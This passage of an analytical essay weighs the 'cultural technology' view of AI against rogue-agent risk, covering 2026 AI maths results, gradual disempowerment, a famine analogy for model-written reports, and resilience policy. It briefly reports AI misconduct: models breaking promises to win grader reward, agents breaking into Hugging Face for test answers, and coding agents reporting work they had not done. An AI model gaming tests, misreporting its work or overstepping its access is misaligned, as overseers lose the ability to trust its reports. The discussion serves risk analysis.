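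The manuscript was also very badly written. Moshkovitz found the citations often irrelevant and confusing, and had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble basic claims from passages scattered through the paper. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version of the refutation of his own hypothesis completely unreadable. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT prepared a clearer version before the release. These papers came closer to getting the new idea right and the conventions of a scientific paper wrong, which is the opposite of what one would expect from an imitation engine.

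### Recombination, checking and experiment

The word "discovery" covers several abilities here, and proponents of the framing did not treat them alike. They always allowed that models could combine known ideas. Farrell wrote in his essay on the four versions of the framing that if conventions do much of our thinking for us, "we might be able to do a lot more" by combining them in new ways. Shalizi was more doubtful. He wrote in an April 2025 footnote that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish feats beyond any individual mind, but that if large models do so too, he had no idea what those feats might be, though he added that we might find out.

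Searching with a checker that rejects errors is a different ability, which the people who proposed the cultural-technology framing hardly discussed. A system that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who has to read every attempt. But in 5,000 attempts it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and a reliable checker can find that answer without anyone reading the failures. The checker's verdict also doesn't depend on what people have written, so it can provide some of the feedback a child gets from the external world. Training that rewards valid proofs serves truth-seeking, whether it adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones. The 2023 claim by Yiu and colleagues that nothing in the training of language models does so is therefore not true of models trained this way.

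The checker deserves only part of the credit for the results of 2026, though. OpenAI's model found the arguments for the ten problems of the summer before it wrote them in Lean. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), found that only about 45% of the October papers came with code for a computer check. The models can apparently produce long valid arguments without having a machine correct each step, although checkers may have helped to train them to do it.

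Yiu and colleagues were firmest in denying that language models could learn new things from contact with a changing world. Mathematics can't refute this claim, because a proof needs no observations. The blicket games come closer, but they take place in small invented worlds where every test is easy to run and gives a clear answer. *Who's working on it* argues that once an AI can suggest physical experiments, see the results and try again, one of the most important differences between it and a human scientist disappears. That may well be right, but researchers would have to connect such a system to a laboratory, and the autumn's proofs are little evidence of how well it would work there.

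There is some evidence about how models handle the step before an experiment, when a scientist decides what might be true. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues, including Evans, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, had models generate hypotheses from the puzzles in scientists' own papers and asked the scientists to rate the hypotheses. The 6,749 participants came from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Models without long reasoning tended to converge on similar hypotheses, as the smoothing argument would suggest, but reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own.

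However, every model proposed far fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis is the hypothesis that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does nothing. Rarely proposing one is a serious fault in an experimenter, because someone who never suspects that the drug does nothing will keep looking for the dose at which it works.

MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* describes CausalGame, a benchmark in which an agent has to understand a simulated system well enough to win a game involving drones. The agents carry out the steps of research but rarely work out why the surviving drones survive, and they usually lose.

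### Which dangerous discoveries have a checker?

The difference between checked search and physical experiment matters for risk because some dangerous discoveries are easy to check. A computer can test in seconds whether an attack on a piece of software works. Developing a new weapon or disease would require materials, equipment and slow trials, so a model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it could develop one.

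Of the recent mathematical results, those in cryptography are the most closely related to security. Willison notes that in July 2026 Anthropic reported cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, after spending $100,000 on the model's output. Anthropic had instructed the model to ignore easy findings and look for difficult ones. OpenAI's ten results that summer included one in lattice cryptography, which relies on regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard, and designers have based new encryption on this problem because they hope that even quantum computers can't solve it.

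The October release contained no cryptography, which Aaronson found conspicuous. His sources told him that the AI companies had discreetly begun to investigate whether their latest models could break important cryptographic systems. The weaknesses Anthropic reported in July are already hard to reconcile with the hope that AI systems will be limited to attacks people know.

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each measurement takes time and money and is somewhat noisy. Much of a researcher's skill also lies in deciding which results are worth pursuing and whether the evidence supports them, and no tool checks those judgments the way Lean checks proofs. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

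Even in mathematics, some of AI's progress has come from extending human methods. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026), the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. This is a strong example of AI making accumulated human knowledge more powerful, as Farrell and colleagues describe.

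These limits are a reason to doubt that AI will soon do all AI research by itself. But AI could speed up that research considerably without inventing anything as original as the Unique Games proof, because applying known methods faster and more widely also produces better models.

### Solving problems and having aims

A system can be extraordinarily good at reaching whatever goal it is given and have no goal when nobody gives it one. Aaronson's nine-year-old son told him that OpenAI shouldn't release its new model, because anything that could solve all those maths problems couldn't possibly be safe. Many adults reason the same way, but their conclusion also needs the premise that the model has goals of its own. People chose the 4,000 problems and gave them to the model, which attempted each one. Nothing in the manuscripts suggests that it preferred one theorem to another or tried to do anything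 except the mathematics.

The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic asked its model to look for them, and skill at finding weaknesses is useful to people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them.

The autumn's discoveries therefore bear on the fourth premise of the argument for rogue-agent risk, which is about capability, but not on the second, which is about unintended ends. Evidence for the second comes from cases such as the o3 checkpoints that broke their promises when they believed the grader would reward it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. The discoveries have greatly weakened the hope that a model pursuing the wrong goal would at least be limited to methods its overseers had read about. That hope is just as weak when a person with bad intentions sets the goal.

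## Which catastrophes could happen without a rogue agent?

At least two kinds of catastrophe could happen without a machine that has its own aims. A government can act on a false picture of its country until millions of people have died, and people can lose their influence over institutions that no longer need them. The first happened long before language models existed. The cultural-technology framing has much to add here because two of the people who proposed it were writing about dangerous systems without intentions before most people had heard of chatbots.

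In forecasts about AI, the Singularity is the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to understand or control. Shalizi's blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues, half in jest, that it has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. Its products included modern markets and bureaucracies, "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing" that treat people "like straw dogs", the ritual figures that the ancient Chinese threw away after use. Shalizi thinks these systems have an "implacable drive" to expand, and he chose "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human.

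Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, applied the idea to language models, which they presented as young relatives of markets and bureaucracies. In a market, someone can lose a job because a price fell on another continent, even though nobody wished that person harm, and there is nobody to plead with. Farrell and Shalizi write that such systems are "simply incapable of caring if they crush the powerless", a passage Farrell later quoted in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Danzig, in *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, groups all three together because each reduces reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, prices or entries on forms, and looks for patterns in them.

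Farrell (2023) makes a longer version of the argument in *Shoggoths amongst us*, and concludes that machine learning systems will revolt against people only in the sense that older monsters, markets and bureaucracies, already have. He means this as a reason to stop worrying about the Singularity. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because the history of markets and bureaucracies includes the deadliest famine ever recorded.

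### House prices and harvests

A summary can do harm, and Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that overlooked the housing market before 2008. The banks watched only a few variables, including inflation, and the main American consumer price index includes rents but not house prices. House prices could therefore soar while measured inflation stayed low.

Central bankers, lenders and home buyers all relied on the apparent stability. As long as prices kept rising, a borrower who couldn't afford the repayments could sell the house or take out a bigger loan, so few lenders lost money. Their good records made new loans look safe, and those loans pushed prices up further, which helped keep losses low and hid the growing risk.

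Even insiders misjudged the housing bubble. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites research finding that most of the Wall Street employees who turned mortgages into securities were buying homes for themselves at the peak of the bubble rather than selling. Shortly before the bank Lehman Brothers failed, its chief executive fired two chief risk managers who disagreed with him.

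Millions of people lost their homes or jobs in the crash, but it came nowhere near causing mass death. House prices were public, so everyone could see them fall, and governments began rescuing banks within weeks.

China had no such alarm during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialisation. In 1958, Mao promoted officials who shared his optimism and punished those who urged caution, so local officials competed to report miraculous harvests. Fan and colleagues recount that the highest reported rice yield rose from 3,275 jin per mu in July to 60,437 in September, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, dozens of times what good fields produce today. All 22 provinces for which they give figures exaggerated that year's harvest, Jilin by 13% and Shandong by 308%.

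The leaders in Beijing knew that the harvest reports were inflated but still badly overestimated the harvest. In November 1958, after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture estimated it at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the real figure was about 200 million.

They then made plans for the surplus they thought they had. They moved farm workers into industry, cut the area planted with grain by about a tenth, and in 1959 exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The harvest fell by 15% that year, but the state took at least 10% more grain from the countryside. In 1960, more than ten million people died of hunger.

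Almost every channel that could have corrected the error had closed. The state had abolished private grain markets, so prices could not rise and reveal the shortage. Newspapers printed the records, local governments controlled the statisticians, and local officials staged the inspection tours. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports, Mao purged him. Late in 1960, when Mao finally doubted the reports, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

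Fan and colleagues infer who knew about the famine from where the grain went. In 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces were already returning more grain to the peasants, so they evidently knew. The central government did not begin to favour those provinces until 1961. This delay is weaker evidence that the central government did not know, since a leader who knew about the deaths and accepted them might have moved the grain in the same way, although such a leader would have had no reason to plant less grain.

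False reports were not the only cause of the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) find that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation, and that the provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates. They blame quotas that the state set in advance, based on past harvests. Suppose the state expects one region to grow 100 sacks per family and another to grow 60. It plans to leave each family 50, so it demands 50 sacks per family from the first region and 10 from the second. Both harvests then fall by a quarter, to 75 and 45, but the quotas stay the same. Families in the first region keep 25 sacks and those in the second keep 35. If a family needs 30 sacks to survive, families in the first region starve even though they grew more food.

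Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths, which historians estimate at 16.5 to 45 million in total. Fan and colleagues reply that the state had reduced its quotas after the floods of 1954 and 1956, so it could adjust them when it knew about a bad harvest. The two accounts differ over why the harvest figure was wrong, but in both, officials took food from starving people because they relied on a figure that no longer matched the actual harvest.

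### When models write the reports

A government that relied on model-written reports could repeat this pattern without anyone lying. Suppose a health ministry receives weekly reports from 4,000 clinics and gives more money to those with short waiting times. A nurse tells a model that she sent twelve people home untested because the kits had run out. The model follows the usual style of such reports and writes that demand exceeded testing capacity on some days.

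At the ministry, another model condenses the 4,000 reports into two pages. Thirty clinics, fewer than one in a hundred, mentioned an unusual pneumonia, but the summary leaves it out because it covers only what most clinics said. The minister reads that waiting times are falling and moves staff elsewhere. With fewer staff, the clinics do fewer tests and record fewer cases, so the next summary looks even better. The ministry then closes its regional inspectorates because the reports are now clear and cheap.

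According to Farrell and colleagues, models are least accurate about what is rare or new, which is the reason to expect the omission in the middle of this story. Other errors could also occur, because coding agents sometimes report work they haven't done, and agents in teams can leave it to another agent to report a deadly fault.

A model could also prevent the disaster. If the ministry asked it to list everything unusual, it could find the thirty clinics in minutes, which no office of human readers could do. But under Mao, provincial officials knew about the famine and kept quiet, so the government's problem wasn't a lack of readers. Much depends on what the minister asks for and whether people who report bad news suffer for it.

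A company could make the same mistakes, but it would usually run out of customers or money before it had killed many people. An error becomes a catastrophe only if the organisation controls something people can't live without and the error lasts long enough to kill many of them. Newspapers, prices, courts and complaints from victims' relatives must also fail to correct it. Few rich democracies meet this last condition today, but they would come closer if the same few models also wrote the news and answered the complaints.

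### Institutions that stop needing people

The Chinese state depended on its peasants, and it eventually changed course. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if states, economies and cultures no longer needed people. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because the systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

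People do most of the work and most of the buying in the economy. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems could do almost any job more cheaply, a firm that kept its staff would lose business to one that didn't. Firms can copy an AI system, while a person may need years of training, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would give firms another reason to automate. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so the early statistics would be encouraging.

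People could lose economic power to AI in two ways. In relative disempowerment, they would live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they would be unable to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family might then be unable to afford a heated flat, even with unlimited entertainment.

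Ideas have depended on people to spread them, and this has limited how destructive they can become. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out, and a movement that ruined all its followers would soon have nobody left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will disappear once AI systems can write, pass on and choose ideas themselves. They give a small early example, "Sydney", the moody persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

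Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, explain more fully how machines alter culture. They treat culture as an evolving system with three parts: variation, the range of ideas and practices; transmission, how these pass from person to person; and selection, which makes some more common than others. Between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder added to the variation in European culture, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived interest in classical ideas changed selection. The paper argues that intelligent machines are changing all three at once. Image generators and game-playing programs produce new images and strategies, chatbots teach people, and recommendation systems select what people see and whom they meet.

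In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would make once in 10,000 times. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied AlphaGo's moves and found new ones that neither people nor AlphaGo had played. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) places this work and the *Science* article in one body of theory. However, Farrell and colleagues stress how models reorganise what people have made, while AlphaGo learned the move by playing against itself.

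People didn't lose control in Go, because they could learn from the machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested this kind of learning in a laboratory, with groups of eight that passed strategies down through five generations. In half of the groups, three members of the first generation were machines. Strategies that people seldom found on their own but could easily learn survived after the machines had gone. According to the paper, people may be unable to learn or preserve other machine discoveries, and would then have to rely on the machines. Disempowerment is much more likely in that case, because people can't judge or replace what they don't understand.

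Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, and one that relies on soldiers and police needs those forces to obey. Countries that live mainly on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated security forces would remove that protection.

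When one societal system corrects another, it can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem. But citizens would then depend on the government for money instead of funding it, and companies with enormous profits would lobby over how much it paid. All this could happen while every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual AI systems obedient isn't enough, and they say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing the harms that would remain.

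The cultural-technology framing explains how institutions can harm people without intending to, but it doesn't support this argument's forecast that AI will replace nearly everyone inside them. Farrell expected in 2023 that language models would transform markets and bureaucracies, modestly or substantially, and thought the models were less likely to replace them. Someone who doubts that models can do more than recombine human knowledge should also doubt that they can make human thought unnecessary. The results of 2026 have weakened that doubt, although even the best agent still falls short of professional standards on most freelance projects.

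### Collapse by accumulation

Gradual disempowerment could be completed without a sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route, which ends in sudden collapse. She uses "existential risk" to mean a threat of human extinction or an irrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, such a catastrophe would be one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some further event, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic upheaval, which people usually classify as social or ethical problems.

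Weak connections between systems make it much less likely that they will all fail together. Suppose the electricity grid, the payment system and the hospitals each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same year about once in a million years. Now suppose that one failure gives a second system a 50% chance of failing, and that two failures give the third a 50% chance. All three will then fail together about once in 135 years, even though no system has become more likely to fail first.

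Kasirzadeh's argument depends on critical thresholds, points beyond which a weakened society can't recover, but she leaves locating them to other research. This is a serious gap because societies have survived world wars, and without some idea of where the thresholds lie, it is hard to distinguish a society approaching collapse from one in a temporary crisis.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that both slow scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they extend current trends and leave out the strikes, political parties, boycotts and riots that such trends usually provoke. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by rushing to withdraw their money. But if enough people believed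 that AI would make them powerless, they might prevent that while they still could.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people may notice, but argue that the same process weakens the means of resistance. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and companies that profit from automation can spend those profits persuading voters and governments to allow more of it. In the milder version, people would also be getting richer, so they might not want to stop it.

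Workers have the most leverage before machines can replace them, but that is when the danger is hardest to prove, and by the time it is obvious their leverage is at its lowest. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would succeed. He also expects that the mere approach of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict, which is one way a fragile society might collapse.

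### From ordinary harms to catastrophe

Of the harms that Farrell and colleagues usually list, job loss and concentrated ownership could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Sameness mostly makes other dangers worse, and bias would rarely be catastrophic.

A biased model can ruin lives by refusing people loans, jobs or medical care. It could cause mass death only if it controlled something like food or armed force and its victims had no other supplier and no way to appeal. Mass death of this kind has happened without AI, when the Chinese state protected its cities' food supply at the peasants' expense. But such a bias usually reflects a political decision, which correcting the model would do little to change.

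The danger of uniformity is that people who rely on the same model will make the same mistake at the same time. If a hundred food importers each misjudge the harvest in their own way, their errors partly cancel out. If they all use one model that misses a crop disease, they will all order too little. The shortage would become a famine only with a second failure, such as low reserves or a closed port.

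Clerks, typists and people who did calculations by hand lost their jobs to earlier technologies, but most of them could find other work. Job losses from AI would be catastrophic only if AI also took the jobs that displaced workers would move into and governments didn't replace the lost income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces such a path, in which widespread use of AI eliminates paid work and people can't afford to survive. An adequate public income would let people survive without paid work, provided they kept enough political power to defend it.

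Concentrated ownership needs the fewest further steps to become catastrophic. Farrell and colleagues worry that the companies that own the models will keep the gains for themselves, which is a problem of distribution. It becomes a catastrophe if the owners, or a government that controls them, can also use AI to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now, because a small group could then hold power permanently against everyone else's wishes. Unlike the other outcomes, this one requires somebody to intend it, but the AI systems would only have to follow orders. Nearly everyone would lose control, but humanity as a whole would not, because a few people would keep it.

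## Does worry about rogue AI draw attention away from present harms?

Worry about rogue AI probably doesn't draw the general public's attention away from present harms, but hardly anyone has measured whether it has this effect on the people who fund research or make laws. Farrell and colleagues' complaint that this worry is a distraction still deserves a proper test, because overlooking job losses or concentrated ownership would be a serious mistake if either could grow into a catastrophe.

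Worry about rogue AI can draw attention away from present harms only if the two compete for something limited, such as time or money. A voter can become more worried about extinction and unemployment at the same time, but a parliament sits for a limited number of days, and a research agency can't spend the same money twice. We therefore can't infer much about parliaments or agencies from evidence that voters aren't distracted.

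### Headlines about extinction

The best evidence on whether worry about rogue AI draws the public's attention away from present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

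Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised AI's perceived capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower people's ratings of present harms, and in February they raised AI's perceived capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

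One result did favour the distraction claim. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted *p* of 0.051). In the larger June experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

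Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, so these ratings don't measure how they would divide limited campaigning time between them. A stricter test would ask people to divide a fixed sum of money between the two. The scale may also be too crude, since participants in June rated existential and present risks as having about equal impact if they happened, which is odd if existential risk means the end of humanity. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading the news throughout the autumn of 2026.

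Later work on campaigning also makes it seem unlikely that warnings about extinction distract the public from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Since warnings about extinction move so few people to act, they can't be drawing many away from other causes.

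*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. This is plausible, because someone who stops trusting AI companies over one danger may be more willing to hear about another. The February result fits this idea, but the June experiment found only weak signs of this effect.

### Who pays for social science

The framing's proponents have stronger evidence that research on AI's social effects is in trouble. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* (*New York Times*, September 2026), Farrell, Gopnik and Evans recall that the social sciences grew out of attempts to understand the Industrial Revolution. The journalist Henry Mayhew, for example, worked out that hundreds of Londoners lived by collecting bones, rags and cigar ends from the street. Farrell and his co-authors think AI calls for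 a similar effort now, just as the United States is dismantling the means to carry it out.

In April 2026, the president's budget request proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's funding by 54% and dissolving its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026), which condemned the plan. McMurray (2026) reported in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* that, by late August, the foundation's latest round of funding opportunities contained nothing for the directorate, and the foundation had not replaced programme officers who left. Meanwhile, Anthropic was offering the social sciences $200 million. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, the philosopher of science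 O'Connor (2026) worries about the harm this offer could do to the field.

But none of this shows that fear of rogue AI diverted the money. Farrell's *How should social science think about AI?* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* essay and blames the administration's cuts and the AI companies' growing influence. The companies are also paying for research on the transition to an AI economy, which hardly draws attention away from jobs and wages. The essay's complaint is that the companies "are more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it." An economist funded by one of these companies could study which clerks will need retraining, but might hesitate to ask whether the company should be selling the product that replaces them.

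Farrell does blame fear of AI for the state of the news. He complains of "bong-hit P(d00m)ing" in that week's commentary, which followed reports of security breaches by AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic employee who feared for human survival. The phrase plays on "P(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Newspaper space is limited, so such commentary could displace coverage of present harms, but Farrell doesn't count articles to check whether it did.

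Researchers could look for the same effect in funding by comparing grants for work on bias, surveillance or jobs before and after May 2023. That month, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and the results would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and attracted money to almost everything connected with AI.

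### The civil servants who would soon be redundant

For government, the framing's best evidence is a story about the US civil service. In 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) dismissed large numbers of federal staff. Farrell and Shalizi recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that, shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked someone close to the project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, would arrive in 2026, and the government would then have to abolish most of the jobs anyway.

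Farrell and Shalizi explain why the idea appealed to reformers. Someone who thinks officials exist only to carry out a leader's orders, and who expects AGI soon, will see machines as better officials. But officials also have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. The agency that ran American public works in the 1930s had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no order from above could settle every such choice. The forecast that AGI would arrive soon has also held up poorly. As of December 2026, even the best agent can't match professionals on most freelance projects.

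One remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence about why a government acted, and Farrell and Shalizi say that speculation about AGI isn't entirely to blame. The story supports the complaint about superintelligence talk only as it applies to optimists, not to people who fear rogue AI. The person expected machines that would do as they were told, whereas someone who feared that AI agents would deceive their overseers would have good reason to keep experienced officials.

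Policymakers have discussed both the fear of rogue AI and the complaint that it distracts from present harms. The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Neither source identifies a law on present harms that failed because legislators were focused on extinction risk.

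Some who warn governments about loss of control have adopted a view of AI much like that of Farrell and colleagues. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, warns that advanced AI may not be controllable. It also describes AI's risks as systemic, arising from how capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact, so a legislator who read it would learn about both loss of control and these systemic risks.

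### What a smaller risk is still worth

Attention could also shift away from rogue AI, since people who come to see language models as a kind of library may stop preparing for agents that act against their makers. No experiment seems to have tested this, but simple arithmetic shows how much a change of view ought to matter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 5% chance of happening. Precautions that cut the risk by a fifth, to 4%, remove one percentage point of risk, so it is worth spending up to 1% of the possible loss on them, or $100 billion. If the risk is only 0.5%, the same precautions cut it to 0.4% and are worth up to 0.1% of the loss, or $10 billion.

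Suppose someone is 90% sure that the cultural-technology framing is right and that large models therefore can't go rogue. Suppose she also puts the risk at 5% if the framing is wrong. Her overall estimate is then 0.5%, and the budget is a tenth of what it would be if she were sure the framing was wrong. She would have to be certain the framing was right to cut the budget to zero, and that certainty is hard to justify now that agents have broken into a company's systems to find the answers to a test.

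One problem with this kind of calculation is that a large enough loss would justify precautions against any danger anyone can name. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, distrust it for a related reason, given in the title of an essay they list in *At a glance*, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their best-known essay, gives their comparison with insurance. An insurer can price fire cover from records of past fires, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes.

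They are right that the 5% in the illustration has no such foundation, but neither does 0%. A government that spends nothing on precautions is acting as though the risk were negligible or the precautions useless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that further evidence can resolve from uncertainty that it can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement can settle an analyst's estimate of the chance of nuclear war, because it depends on how the next decade unfolds. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the first category, since research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to them, puts it in the second.

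The choice affects when to act more than whether to act. Funding research and delaying burdensome restrictions makes sense if the research will soon settle the matter, but otherwise there is little to gain by waiting. Still, the astronomers didn't treat a 2% chance as zero, and tracking an asteroid is itself a precaution.

A more damaging objection is that the illustration assumes precautions work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A measure that is as likely to raise the risk by a fifth as to lower it by a fifth does not reduce the risk on average, however high the risk is. So the choice of precaution matters at least as much as the estimate of the risk.

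### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal. Thompson agrees with them that AI's effects on employment have been slow so far, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

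They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, if it burdens companies that make a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it, or if the executive imposes it without the usual lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be.

They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly published models are only months behind the best private ones. To delay the spread by more than those months, a government would have to restrict open models, approve each new release and perhaps control where researchers may work. They fear the government would then claim the same powers over the next technology.

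Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define as a system's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. The lasting remedy was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported security holes, rather than a ban on computers. Programs that search for such holes automatically have far outperformed people for years. Anyone can download these programs, but defenders use them in their own work too. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. Both measures help whether or not an attacker used AI.

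The essay is about people who misuse AI, but much of its advice, especially on cybersecurity, applies to AI that misbehaves by itself too. However, resilience also relies on recovery, and according to the argument for rogue-agent risk, people could not recover from losing control of AI. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but if an AI system is capable enough to prevent any such recovery, the defences have to work the first time.

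*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people using AI will remain more capable than AI alone. It cites chess, where strong players once improved on a computer's choices but, by the paper's account, could no longer help by about 2013. If defending a power grid goes the same way, the defenders will themselves be AI systems. Resilience would then depend on those systems following instructions, which people who fear rogue agents doubt they will do.

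Yet the reply, which disagrees with nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, suggests that their policies may be correct for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so abnormal, the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

According to the May essay, governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the federal government is bad at all of these. Ordering a few companies to act is much easier. The essay warns that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, they may have to take extraordinary measures later that cost more and protect less.

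The following month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The order followed an April announcement that Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. The executive branch acted alone, in anticipation of harm, and targeted the developer, so the order has all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

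### The White House Accord

Audits are much less divisive. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides of their debate support, but as of May they had seen no concrete federal action on any of them.

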